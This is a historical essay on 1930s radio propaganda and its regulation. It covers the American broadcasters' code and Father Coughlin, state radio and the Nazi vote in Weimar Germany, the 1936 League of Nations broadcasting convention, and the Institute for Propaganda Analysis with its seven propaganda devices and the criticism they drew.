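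The code took effect on 1 October 1939, and within days a compliance committee ruled that the ban covered talks like Coughlin's. About 44 stations were carrying him, and he was spending an estimated $6,600 a week on airtime and telephone lines. The association could not order the stations to drop him. There had been talk of expelling stations that disobeyed, but Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939) described expulsion as unlikely. Elliott Roosevelt, the president's son, who ran a Texas network and gave opinionated talks himself, left the association.

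Existing contracts also remained valid, and Variety (1939) reported that most of Coughlin's ran into 1940. John Shepard, whose Boston station WAAB had got into trouble with the FCC over its editorials, planned to keep Coughlin on the air until October 1940. Stations in Syracuse, Rochester and Columbus dropped him. WTAG in Worcester, Massachusetts, did too, but its Worcester rival WORC promptly took him on.

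The promise of free time for replies had mixed results. Coughlin was campaigning against a proposal to lift the embargo on arms sales to countries at war. A committee under William Allen White, a Kansas newspaper editor, asked all 44 stations for a free slot on 15 October, straight after his talk. At least fifteen agreed, including WJR and WAAB, according to Broadcasting (1939).

### "The first shackle"

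John Patt, an executive of WJR and its sister station WGAR in Cleveland, opposed the code in a telegram to the committee. He called the rule on controversy "the first shackle on freedom of speech on the radio". He argued that it took away broadcasters' judgment about what served the public and would prevent commentators with sponsors from expressing an opinion. In his view, commentators who still wanted to give opinions would have to move to unsponsored slots at obscure hours, and entertainment would fill the evenings. Patt accepted that free speech could lead to excesses but preferred them to restrictions. He said his stations had always offered opponents time on equal terms.

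The American Civil Liberties Union defended the code. Its lawyers pointed out that WJR had recently refused to broadcast a reply to Coughlin by Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister from Toledo. In their view, Patt's real complaint was that "the profit has been taken out of free speech". They thought the code served free speech better than an open market in airtime because it put people without money on the same footing as people with it. The broadcasters replied that they were not denying anyone the right to speak and that listeners would now hear both sides. They added that none of the commentators Patt had named was currently a controversial speaker. Only Elliott Roosevelt, whom Patt had not mentioned, was giving personal opinions.

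A weakness of the code was that the broadcasters decided what counted as controversial. They cleared W. J. Cameron, who gave talks during the Ford Motor Company's Sunday concert, because they said he was not currently taking sides. They barred stations from selling time to supporters of the Townsend Plan, a popular scheme for old-age pensions, except in California, where a pension proposal was on the ballot. The rule also applied to Cole, who had been buying time to answer Coughlin. Cole still called it fair and said he would keep his talks uncontroversial, so Coughlin's critics lost a speaker too.

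The union's argument about equality depended on stations giving time away, and the code set no minimum. The New York *Daily News*, in an editorial that *Broadcasting* summarised, dismissed the promise of free time as "flossy chatter" and predicted that stations would offer only the hours nobody wanted. Patt's complaint about censorship is weaker, since Coughlin had never had a right to anyone's station. But when nearly all the stations selling time agree to refuse a speaker, he may be no better off than under a government ban, and he has no hearing or appeal like those Brinkley and Shuler had.

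### Why Coughlin lost his stations

Coughlin's agent spent the summer of 1940 looking for stations for a new series due to start in October. No New York station would take him, and only small, outlying ones seemed likely to, according to JTA's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940). That autumn he told his congregation that he would not return to the air and that the stations' replies would explain why.

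The code probably mattered most because it let stations refuse Coughlin together. Other stations had sold him time after CBS dropped him in 1931, and 48 kept broadcasting him after WMCA refused him in 1938. An owner who turned him down gave up income that a competitor might take, as WORC had done in Worcester, and risked being picketed. After the code, an owner could refuse him by pointing to a rule that applied to everyone. The association called the outcome "a real milestone in self regulation" and said that its headquarters had contacted no station about him, apart from a committee statement on his proposed political talks.

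Still, the code's wording does not fully explain what happened. Coughlin had announced that he would discuss the presidential campaign, and his newspaper had already endorsed Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate. Broadcasting's *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated* had pointed out a year earlier that, under the code, he could buy time to support or oppose a candidate during a campaign. Many owners seem to have had other reasons for not wanting him.

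The war gave stations a reason to refuse Coughlin. In January 1940 the FBI arrested seventeen of his followers. Smithsonian Magazine describes them as members of a Nazi spy ring, but prosecutors accused them of plotting to overthrow the government and won no convictions. Coughlin's agent was approaching stations within weeks of the fall of France, when sympathy for Germany was becoming unpopular. Because the war and the code took hold in the same twelve months, it is difficult to say how well the code would have worked in peacetime.

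The government exerted pressure mostly through its power over licences. The FCC said it had played no part in drafting or enforcing the code, but it received complaints and agreed to look into WJR's refusal to broadcast Cole. The president's secretary, Stephen Early, had suggested leaving broadcasters alone as long as they behaved themselves, according to the Heinl Radio Business Letter's *FCC to Probe Bar on Anti-Coughlin Speech* (1939). Shepard's lawyer warned the compliance committee that if it publicly named a station for defying the code, rivals might apply for that station's frequency. Every licence came up for renewal, and owners knew what had happened to Shuler, so their consent to the code was only partly voluntary.

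The Church was the last to act against Coughlin, although prominent Catholics had opposed him for years and the National Council of Catholic Men had praised the code. His superiors had more direct authority over him than any broadcaster, but they did not order him out of politics until 1942, two years after he had left the air. That year the government also used the Espionage Act, the law under which Debs had gone to prison, to ban *Social Justice* from the mails.

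Wang's estimates suggest that the effects of Coughlin's broadcasts lasted after he lost access to radio. In places where the signal had been strongest in 1936, support for Roosevelt was still about three points lower in 1940 and 1944, and the gap did not close until 1972. Using the 1939 stations, Wang also found that a signal one standard deviation stronger made a city about nine points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. This is a very large effect, since only about 6 per cent of the cities had a branch. The same signal did not predict where the Bund's predecessor had branches in 1934, before Coughlin turned openly antisemitic, which supports Wang's interpretation. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, war bond sales per person in 1944 were 17 per cent lower.

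The evidence on later attitudes to Jews is much weaker. In surveys between 1964 and 1992, people in places with a stronger 1939 signal felt about one point cooler towards Jews on a hundred-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant when Wang compared people within the same state, and many respondents had presumably grown up elsewhere. None of these estimates measures the code's effect. That would require comparing cities where Coughlin went silent in 1939 with cities where he could still be heard in 1940, which Wang did not do.

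## State radio in Germany and the 1936 treaty on broadcasting

When one American station dropped Coughlin, he could try to buy an hour from another. German politicians had no such alternative, because the state controlled radio from the start. The national post office ran the transmitters and collected two marks a month from everyone who registered a set. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, used this control to keep party politics, and later the extremist parties, off the air. Adolf Hitler gained control of the system in January 1933.

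### Supervised neutrality

Germany's earliest rule on radio barred private households from receiving broadcasts. The government kept the ban until 1923 because it feared that plotters would use broadcasts to spread plans for a coup, according to the editors' introduction to Großmann's *The Radio Critic* (1926). The fear was reasonable, since right-wing troops had occupied Berlin in 1920. Interior Ministry officials also worried that political parties would use radio to divide a fragile country, according to *Listening to the most delightful things*, an article from the Schirn art museum in Frankfurt.

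In 1923 and 1924 the post office and private investors set up nine regional radio companies. They mostly broadcast concerts, plays, lectures and weather reports, and their local news included shop prices and police appeals for witnesses. Political news came from a single agency, Dradag. The government soon took a majority stake in it and required its editors to follow official positions, according to Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues' *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015).

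Ministers took longer to decide what to do about elections. In May 1924, when 16,000 people subscribed, Dradag gave five parties fifteen minutes of airtime each. By the December election there were more than 460,000 registered listeners, and no candidate got any airtime. Two presidential candidates spoke on the radio in 1925, but the Communist, Ernst Thälmann, was not allowed to.

New guidelines in 1926 banned party politics from the air and gave each regional company a committee to supervise its political content. Organisation charts from the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive, show who sat on these committees in January 1928. The Silesian committee had one member from the national government, who chaired it, and two from Prussia, the largest German state. The East Prussian committee had the same mix, but one of the Prussian members chaired it, so the national government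 had no majority on either committee. The supervision was not very independent of the companies, though, since two of the three Silesian committee members also sat on that company's board.

The critic Siegfried Kracauer found the results empty. In *Klebemappe 1932* (Kracauer, 1932), a scrapbook of his articles, he complained that the broadcasters had no aim of their own and simply balanced each move to one side with a move to the other. He remembered a discussion of compulsory labour service in which a member of a nationalist league and a Social Democratic student each presented their organisation's position and found no common ground. He blamed this partly on German public life, where members of different parties hardly seemed to share a thought.

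The ban on politics lasted until the government wanted to campaign. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for paying war reparations. The interior minister, Carl Severing, attacked their proposal on the radio that October, and from then on ministers used radio more and more. In the presidential election of spring 1932, the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, got airtime, but his main opponent, Hitler, and the other candidates did not.

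Adena and colleagues counted politicians' radio appearances in each parliamentary campaign:

| Election | Access to radio during the campaign | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No campaign broadcasts | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and Communists | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | Government 16 appearances, Nazis 3 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Government 17 appearances, Nazis none | 33.1% |
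| March 1933 | Nazis 28 appearances, their coalition partner 12, other parties blocked | 43.9% |

The Nazi vote rose fastest while the party was almost entirely off the air. But the Depression was driving voters to extreme parties at the same time, so the rise does not show that keeping the party off the radio failed.

### Papen's reform and Hitler's inheritance

Franz von Papen, a conservative who became chancellor in June 1932, governed by presidential decree and wanted the parties out of radio altogether. Wilke notes that he removed the Interior Ministry official responsible for press, radio and film. His government abolished the supervisory committees. According to Kracauer, some people called this step "depoliticisation". The government also put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers defended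 their policies in speeches that were supposed to be unpolitical. In July Papen deposed the elected government of Prussia, which had chosen most of the supervisors in Silesia and East Prussia.

Kracauer, who had disliked the old neutrality, thought the new management was worse. The radio commissioner, Erich Scholz, promised something higher than fleeting entertainment, while the programme director in Berlin told people not to look down on other people's taste for waltzes and hit songs. After following a week of Berlin programmes in October, Kracauer concluded that the reformers knew no better than their predecessors what to put in the space between the parties.

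The reform kept Hitler off the air that autumn. Papen spoke nine times in the November campaign and attacked him, and the Nazis were given no chance to reply. But the arrangement depended on who was chancellor, and on 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler, after negotiations in which Papen had hoped to constrain him. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, spoke on it sixteen times in the next five weeks. Earlier chancellors had already established that governments could campaign on the radio and shut out their opponents, so his government did not have to seize a transmitter.

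After the March election a new propaganda ministry under Joseph Goebbels took charge of radio and dismissed staff it considered unreliable, although it did not have complete control until the autumn. That year the regime also arrested former managers, including Hans Bredow, the postal official who had built up German broadcasting. To gain more listeners, Goebbels ordered the mass production of a cheap set, exempted more people from the fee and had local party branches organise group listening. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to almost two-thirds by 1938.

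### Radio and the Nazi vote

In August 1933, Goebbels told an audience at the Berlin radio exhibition that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without radio. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Some historians have agreed with him, while others think his boasts misled later writers about how well the propaganda worked.

Adena and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing reception in more than 900 districts, much as Wang later did for Coughlin. Much of Germany is too flat to rely on hills alone, so they also had to use distance from the transmitters. This leaves a weakness that Wang avoided, because the transmitters stood in or near big cities. To reduce the problem, they adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupation, religion and earlier votes, among other things. They also followed the same districts from one election to the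 next as the network grew. In simplified form, their main equation was:

*Nazi vote share = β × slant × radio exposure + district effects + election effects + controls + error*

Slant was 0 in 1928, when radio was apolitical; −1 from 1929 to 1932, when it favoured the government; and +1 in 1933, when it favoured the Nazis. The district effects remove the influence of any district characteristic that stayed the same, such as long-standing loyalty to a party. If broadcasts moved voters in the direction of their content, β should be positive, meaning that more radio should reduce the Nazi vote from 1929 to 1932 and increase it in 1933.

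Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won about 22 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18, not far behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5. They also estimate that without radio from January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0 per cent that March instead of 43.9. That difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

The 1930 estimate is the more convincing of the two. Radio had no detectable effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when it carried no politics, so the districts with good reception were not already turning against the party. Adena and colleagues also ran 120 checks on votes from before political broadcasting began. Four were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

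Such checks help less with March 1933, because much more than radio had changed since November. The police now answered to the Nazis, who had arrested Communist leaders and were violently attacking Social Democratic meetings. If intimidation was worse in places with good reception, some of the estimated effect of radio would really be due to intimidation. The estimate also combines the effects of ending anti-Nazi broadcasts and starting pro-Nazi ones, so it does not show how persuasive Hitler's speeches were on their own. An effect of about three points after five weeks is still believable, though it may be surprisingly large given that the Nazi campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers who seldom owned a radio.

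### The same broadcasts in different towns

Elections after March 1933 are poor evidence of what Germans thought, so for later years Adena and colleagues counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the Jews deported from each town before 1942. They treat deportations as a rough measure of local hostility because most Gestapo cases against Jews began when a neighbour denounced someone. On average, towns with better radio reception had more letters and more deportations.

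The average combines opposite effects in different towns. Adena and colleagues identified towns where antisemitism had deep roots by checking which had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. Nazi radio had its largest effect in those towns. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time but had not attacked it, better reception was associated with fewer letters and fewer deportations. The broadcasts seem to have repelled some listeners there.

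This is evidence that the broadcasts changed minds, rather than just signalling to people who already hated Jews that nobody would punish them for acting on it. Such a signal could increase persecution or have no effect, but it is hard to see how it would reduce persecution.

A massacre in 1349 is an indirect measure of what people believed six centuries later. This part of the study also compares different towns instead of following the same town over time, so unrecorded differences between towns are more likely to distort the result. But broadcasts also had more effect where extreme nationalists had done well in the election of December 1924, which supports the finding. How listeners responded depended a lot on what they already believed, which does not support the common fear of the 1920s and 1930s that radio could make a whole nation think alike.

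### Did protection make propaganda easier?

Weimar officials built their controls to protect democracy, but Hitler used them to help destroy it. There is some reason to think that they should never have built them, and that a country with dozens of independent station owners would have been safer. The March election came only five weeks after Hitler took office, and with separate owners, some stations would probably have given his opponents time for at least part of the campaign.

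But private ownership did not protect the newspapers. Germany had thousands of them, with many different owners, yet the government restricted them by decree in February and had closed the independent ones by the summer. A chancellor who had the support of the police could have done the same to private radio stations.

A slightly lower Nazi vote in March might not have saved the republic either. The Nazis and their nationalist partners together won almost 52 per cent, so losing 2.9 points could have cost them their majority. But a simple majority was not enough to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and Hitler got them by keeping the Communist deputies out and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

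Each control also needs to be judged separately. The committees of 1926 divided authority between the national government and the states, but Papen's reform removed that division before Hitler took over the system. The old committees might have slowed him down, though not by much, since his ally Hermann Göring ran the Prussian police from Hitler's first day in office. The earlier decision to let ministers campaign on the radio while excluding their opponents is harder to judge. It probably reduced the Nazi vote in 1930, but it also got Germans used to hearing only the government's side.

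Britain is a useful comparison because it also had a monopoly, with the BBC as the only licensed broadcaster. Listeners' fees funded the BBC, and the government had legal power to forbid broadcasts or take over the stations in an emergency. When the BBC became a public corporation in 1927, the Postmaster General told it to avoid political, religious and industrial controversy and to express no opinions of its own on public policy. In March 1928 he lifted the ban on controversy as an experiment but still barred the BBC from expressing its own opinions.

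The BBC remained cautious, and Winston Churchill complained that it kept him from speaking about India on air. He had wanted to commandeer it during the General Strike of 1926, but the cabinet decided against it. A broadcasting monopoly like Germany's could therefore avoid becoming one party's mouthpiece, at least while the ministers in charge of it expected to face a real opposition at the next election. Germany's controls protected democracy only while democrats ran them.

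### The convention of 1936

National rules were of little use against broadcasts from abroad. In 1933, for example, the Munich station began transmitting Nazi attacks on the Austrian government across the border. The League of Nations held a conference on such broadcasts in Geneva from 17 to 23 September 1936. On the last day, delegates from 28 states signed the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, which the League published in 1937.

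Its first four articles contain the main duties. Each government promised to:

- ban and promptly stop broadcasts that harmed international understanding by inciting people in any territory to acts against the internal order or security of a member state;
- make sure that its stations did not incite war against another member, or acts likely to lead to war;
- ban and promptly stop harmful statements that the broadcasters knew, or should have known, were false, and have errors corrected as soon as possible, even if they came to light only later;
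- make sure that those responsible had checked the accuracy of news about international relations, especially in a crisis.

The fifth article required governments to give one another, on request, material for programmes about their own countries and people. The sixth required them to write the treaty's rules into their instructions to state broadcasters and into the charters and licences of all other broadcasters.

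The convention still allowed propaganda that selected true facts to make a neighbour look bad, as long as it did not amount to incitement. But the first article made no exception for true statements. An accurate programme that urged people to resist a dictator would have broken it if the dictator's country was a member. This was a serious flaw in an agreement that democracies were signing alongside the Soviet Union.

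The convention had elaborate rules for settling disputes but set no deadlines or penalties. Governments had to try diplomacy first, and then any procedure they had already agreed on. If they had none, they had to go to arbitration or to court. If they could not agree on a tribunal, either government could take the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, provided both accepted its statute. Otherwise, either could take it to an arbitral tribunal under the Hague Convention of 1907. Before any of these steps, they could jointly ask the League's committee on intellectual cooperation to help.

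### Who stayed out

Britain, France, the Soviet Union, India, Spain and much of Latin America signed the treaty. Germany, which had announced its departure from the League in 1933, did not, and neither did Japan or the United States. The American government would have had trouble carrying out the treaty's promises anyway, because US law denied the radio commissioners the power of censorship. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936), Italy took a prominent part in the talks but withdrew shortly before they ended, and Hungary also declined to sign. Lord Cranborne, who signed for Britain, called the agreement a first step.

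Several signatories doubted that the procedure would protect them. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, two months into a civil war, reserved the right to stop harmful propaganda "by all possible means" if the official procedure was too slow. The Soviet delegate claimed a right to retaliate while a dispute was pending. The delegate also said that the convention should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations, which hostile neighbours were the most likely to lack.

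The convention came into force on 2 April 1938, sixty days after the sixth ratification. Three weeks earlier Germany had annexed Austria, one of the signatories. In May, a minister told the British Parliament that the Soviet government had still not ratified the convention (Hansard, 1938).

The convention probably achieved so little mainly because Germany and Italy did not join. Italy, for example, had been broadcasting anti-British programmes in Arabic from Bari. Britain could not use the convention against a country that had not signed it, so the BBC launched its own Arabic service in January 1938, and in April the two governments signed a separate agreement to avoid hostile propaganda.

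Wider membership might not have helped much. Each government had to police its own stations, so the convention worked worst where the government itself broadcast propaganda, as in Germany. A false report could also do its damage in an evening, before any court could meet. The Permanent Court never decided a case under the convention, and Europe was at war seventeen months after the convention took effect.

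The 1936 treaty is still in force, at least on paper. New Zealand ratified it in January 1938, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade lists it as current, as does Malta's foreign ministry. The Soviet Union did not ratify it until 1983. Four states, including Britain and France, withdrew between 1982 and 1985. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1990), Mongolia gave up a reservation in July 1990 that it had made on joining.

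## The Institute for Propaganda Analysis and why it closed

The governments that signed the 1936 convention promised to control what their stations broadcast. Clyde Miller, who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, wanted instead to teach people to listen more critically. At a meeting in Boston in March 1937, he met Edward Filene, a department-store owner who gave money to liberal causes. Filene feared that Americans were losing the ability to judge what they heard, and he asked for ideas. Miller drafted a proposal with James Mendenhall of the experimental Lincoln School, and at a second meeting, in New York, Filene offered him $10,000.

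*Teaching about Propaganda* (Hobbs and McGee) says Filene spent more than $1 million on the project, which is hard to believe. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis reported in 1938 that it had started with $10,000 from Filene's Good Will Fund, and early that year Miller was already blaming a lack of money for the Institute's silence on controversial subjects.

Filene had wanted something more partisan. He supported Roosevelt's New Deal and thought newspaper owners and bankers were turning the public against it. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, quotes a June 1937 letter in which Filene told Miller he was interested "only from the practical side". He expected to give less if the work turned out to be largely "scientific" rather than real propaganda to beat the pressure groups. He died a month before the first bulletin appeared. The Institute's charter committed it to research and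 education and barred it from engaging in propaganda or trying to influence legislation.

Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, was its first president. The historian Charles Beard, the sociologist Robert Lynd and a Harvard geologist, Kirtley Mather, also joined the board. Miller ran the office as secretary. Subscribers paid $2 a year for a monthly bulletin, *Propaganda Analysis*, which first appeared in October 1937.

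### The seven devices

The second bulletin, in November 1937, listed seven tricks that propagandists use. The article was unsigned, but Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, shows from letters and interviews that Miller wrote it. He badly needed material for the early issues and adapted notes from his classes. A version he had written the year before listed only six tricks, leaving out "plain folks" and calling transfer "flag waving".

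| Device | What the propagandist does | An example from the 1937 bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | Gives something a bad label so that people reject it without looking at the evidence | The politician Al Smith implied that Roosevelt was a communist. Smith's own opponents had called him a tool of the Pope |
| Glittering generalities | Attaches a "virtue word" so that people accept something without looking at the evidence | "Social justice"; "the right to work" |
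| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of something people revere | A cartoon of Uncle Sam disapproving of unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Has someone endorse or condemn a thing | A smoker praises the lift he gets from a Camel |
| Plain folks | Appears to be just like the audience | A candidate raids the kitchen for apple pie in front of reporters |
| Card stacking | Selects, distorts or invents facts | Publicity that turns a mediocre candidate into a great thinker |
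| Bandwagon | Tells people that everybody is doing it | "Don't throw your vote away": our man is sure to win |

The categories overlap and vary widely in breadth. Name-calling can be a single word, while card stacking includes lies, censorship, false testimony, omissions and changing the subject. The list helped least with card stacking, the most serious kind of deception, because a reader can see a bad name on the page but can't spot an omission without knowing what the speaker left out. The Institute conceded in its bulletin that card stacking was the hardest to detect, partly because readers often lack "the information necessary to nail the lie".

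It was easy to teach, though. Edgar Dale, a specialist in media education who sat on the board, congratulated Miller on reducing complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Newspapers, ministers, patriotic groups and teachers sent the Institute a great many requests to reprint it. Pupils at Evander Childs High School in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices", in which the devices sing that they "turn up in times of crisis".

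### The ABCs

The December bulletin, "Some ABC's of Propaganda Analysis", focused on the reader and set out seven steps. These begin with finding the conflict behind a piece of propaganda and noticing which side one is already on. The bulletin advised readers to work on current conflicts, because those affect their wages, health and schools, and then to ask where their own opinions came from. It traced those opinions mostly to inheritance and environment, since people tend to believe what their parents, church and neighbours believe, and to trust propagandists who seem to be "our kind of people". Readers turn to the propagandist only after this self-examination, asking who he is, what he wants and whether his interests match those of most citizens. They should suspend judgment until they have the facts.

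The last step was to define vague words, which the Institute called "omnibus words". It reprinted a column by Sam Tucker of the *Decatur Herald* in Illinois, who took a sentence from a politician's speech about liberty, freedom and the fair distribution of rewards. Tucker substituted "blah" for every fine-sounding term he could not define. The result began "Blah and Blah should mean a Blah-blah of the blah of blah".

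The study guide turned these steps into exercises. Members of a discussion group wrote "intellectual autobiographies" explaining what they believed and who they got those beliefs from. Two or three members sat to one side and noted the devices the others used. During a heated argument, the leader could call for a minute of silence and then ask people why they felt so strongly. The Institute thought this was necessary because students who only looked for other people's propaganda would begin to feel "smug and mentally superior".

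Hobbs and McGee find the ABCs closer than the seven devices to how teachers now approach media literacy, and wonder why schools forgot them. They suggest that parents and local leaders may have disliked lessons that treated the family as a source of propaganda. A simpler explanation is that seven labels are easier to memorise and test. The ABCs also took a lot of time. In the 1939 version, finding the facts meant answering nine questions about each propagandist. That version said there is "usually plenty of time to form a conclusion", but Lippmann thought people had only a few minutes a day for public affairs.

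### A Coughlin speech, marked up

The best-known application of the devices was *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (Lee and Lee, 1939), a book about Coughlin by the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee. The Lees gave each device a small symbol and printed it in the text of Coughlin's speeches wherever he used that device. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (1995) explains that a thumb turned down stood for name-calling, a gem for glittering generalities, a theatrical mask for transfer, a seal with ribbons for testimonial, an old shoe for plain folks, an ace of spades for card stacking, and a bandmaster's hat and baton for bandwagon. One of the Lees' examples of a glittering generality was Coughlin's use of "democracy" to sell a "Corporate State", an idea associated with Mussolini's Italy.

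Coughlin's broadcast of 20 November 1938, which led WMCA to refuse him, shows how the method works. The passage below paraphrases part of his argument. The labels follow the Lees' definitions but are not the Lees' own markings.

1. Nazism is a reaction to communism. *(Name-calling)*
2. The persecution of Jews is bad, but communists have persecuted Christians, which is worse. *(Card stacking, bandwagon)*
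3. Jews hold 56 of the 59 seats on the Soviet party's Central Committee. *(Card stacking)*
4. A British government paper shows that the New York bank Kuhn, Loeb and Co. helped to pay for the Russian revolution. *(Testimonial)*

The labels reveal much of how Coughlin's statements persuade. In the first, he relies on listeners' hatred of communism and offers no evidence that the people attacked in Germany that month had anything to do with it. In the second, he changes the subject from Kristallnacht, which fits the Institute's definition of card stacking because that included raising a new issue to make people forget an embarrassing one. He also addresses listeners as Christians who ought to stand with their own group, which is how the Institute described the bandwagon. In the fourth, he asks them to trust a document they have not seen.

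But the labels do not show which statements are true. Communists had persecuted Christians, so the problem with the second statement is its relevance. The third was false, but a listener could find that out only from a list of the committee's members. Its wording did not reveal its Nazi origin. The fourth cited a British paper that did not exist. The Lees listed three unfair uses of testimonial: relying on an untrustworthy source, distorting a trustworthy one, and quoting a reputable source for something it never said. Coughlin's citation belongs under the last, but a listener could not have known that from the speech. The Lees would have marked a real document, accurately quoted, with the same seal and ribbons.

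Name-calling, the simplest device, raises the same difficulty. In an article on the 1936 election, Miller and his assistant Violet Edwards cited Coughlin's description of Roosevelt as "a liar" as an example. The insult might also have been true, and anyone who spotted the device still had to find out whether it was. The 1937 bulletin included "Fascist" in its list of current bad names, so a loyal follower of Coughlin could have dismissed much of what his critics said about him as name-calling.

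The Lees knew that labelling was only a beginning. They told readers to separate the trick from the idea and then judge the idea on the evidence. They also said that fair propagandists used the same devices, since everyone does in ordinary conversation. The advice was sound but depended on listeners caring about evidence. Schiffrin notes that when critics told Coughlin that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed record of a Jewish plot, was a forgery, he replied that it was "factual" even if it was not authentic. A label could probably do little for a listener who accepted that answer.

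### How many people it reached

Schiffrin collects most of the figures. The bulletin had 4,000 subscribers by 1938. The Institute also reported selling more than 18,000 copies of the bulletin, but this figure probably leaves out subscriptions, because 4,000 subscribers would have received that many copies in five months. The Institute corresponded with about 2,500 teachers. The Coughlin book sold around 30,000 copies, and Kirkus Reviews recommended it as "an important weapon" against spurious appeals.

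The Institute's most impressive number was its estimate that a million schoolchildren were using its methods. If those 2,500 teachers did all the teaching, each had to reach 400 pupils. A high-school teacher with several classes could do that in about three years, but only by giving the lessons to nearly every pupil. Other teachers surely used the materials without writing to New York, so a million is possible. The estimate is weak evidence of how much anyone learned, since it would include a child who only copied out the names of the seven propaganda devices.

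More than 400 high schools, colleges and universities took part in an experimental study programme in 1938. At DeWitt Clinton High School in New York, the English teacher Helen Davis gave her pupils "In Defense of Hitler", another student's letter in *Scholastic* magazine. The pupils checked it for errors and prejudice, wrote replies, voted on the best ones and sent those to the magazine. The editors then published their own analysis of the letter and drew up a policy on how the magazine should treat fascism.

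In 1941 Miller wrote that a student who had completed the programme was unlikely to fall for propaganda that taught him to hate Jews or black Americans, and that the approach "does immunize students" against it. He was claiming that the lessons built resistance, meaning that propaganda would move students less than it otherwise would. Enrolment figures and good marks in naming the devices cannot establish that.

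### The critics

Bernays, who had been at the Boston meeting, attacked the Institute within weeks of its opening. He devoted an autumn 1937 issue of his newsletter to it, calling its approach "superficial and unscientific". He argued that nobody could filter propaganda out of public debate and be left with the truth, and said the Institute should promote proper research on public opinion. Bernays worked in public relations, so he had an interest in discrediting people who planned to expose it. But he was right that the Institute had adopted the language of science without doing much research. In reply, Miller asked who knew what absolute truth was and pointed to the distinguished scholars on his board, which Bauer observes was an example of transfer, one of the propaganda devices the Institute itself listed.

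Some of those scholars were uneasy themselves. Beard had read a draft that summer and compared it to a Communist Party tract. He wanted reports "as colorless as a telephone book". When Miller defined a propagandist as anyone who expresses an opinion, Beard wrote in the margin that by this definition science was propaganda too. Lynd passed on a student's remark that the bulletin on the seven devices read like a high-school freshman's summary of Harold Lasswell, a leading academic writer on propaganda.

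Early in 1938 a subscriber complained that the Institute had used famous names to sell "worthless stuff" to "us suckers". Cantril told Miller that the complaint was true enough to hurt. A few weeks later, after reading a draft about business propaganda against the New Deal, he wrote that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle". He feared the bulletin would become a thin sheet that well-meaning teachers forced on elementary pupils. Like Beard, he wanted the staff to find out who was behind particular campaigns and what they hoped to gain.

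Miller's staff moved in that direction. The May 1938 issue on Nazi propaganda still used the seven devices, but it also described unemployment, the grievances of the German middle class and funding from the industrialist Fritz Thyssen. Later issues covered chain stores, British and Japanese propaganda, and the Associated Farmers of California, which the journalist I. F. Stone investigated and described as a front for banks, railroads and large growers. According to Bauer, the labels had mostly disappeared from the bulletin by early 1939 but remained in the teaching materials, so subscribers received the kind of facts needed to judge a claim while many pupils were still learning the list.

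The Institute's choice of targets was also disputed. In 1939 Cantril reported "constant criticism" from people such as the pollster George Gallup, who thought the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually answered that reactionaries produced at least 90 per cent of all propaganda. Cantril still thought it wise to examine the New Deal, the labour unions or the Communists, and a month later the Institute published an issue on Communist propaganda. Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist on the board, had tried to stop it. He accepted that the Institute's reputation required such an analysis but feared that it would help those who equated anything liberal with communism.

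Teachers were more worried about cynicism. One educator wrote in 1939 that the most common objection from those who had tried the lessons was that pupils became "cynical and 'smarty'". Edwards, the Institute's educational director, had already answered this in her 1938 guide for group leaders, writing that a good teacher helps pupils to think critically and act intelligently on everyday problems, and that such a process "will not build attitudes of cynicism and defeatism". She was describing the lessons' aim and gave no evidence of their effect. When Bruce Smith raised the objection again in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941, Miller wrote that perhaps two students in fifty, which would be 40,000 in a million, went through a temporary phase of cynicism or fatalism, and that the great majority came out believing in democracy more strongly.

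The war in Europe made the complaint political. The columnist Max Lerner wrote in 1941 that the Institute was producing a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. He thought the resulting indecision helped Hitler. The critic Lewis Mumford made a similar argument. The objection was serious because the seven devices apply equally well to speeches by Churchill and Goebbels. The Institute always said that readers should judge separately whether a cause was good, but the list didn't help them do that.

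In 1942 the sociologist William Garber made probably the best theoretical criticism. He argued that taking a statement apart does not necessarily lead to understanding it, and that studying verbal tricks misses the social setting that allows them to work. Nazi radio had opposite effects in different German towns, which supports his argument. Garber was a little unfair to the bulletins, which had discussed German society at length, but his criticism fits the classroom list much better.

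### "We say au revoir"

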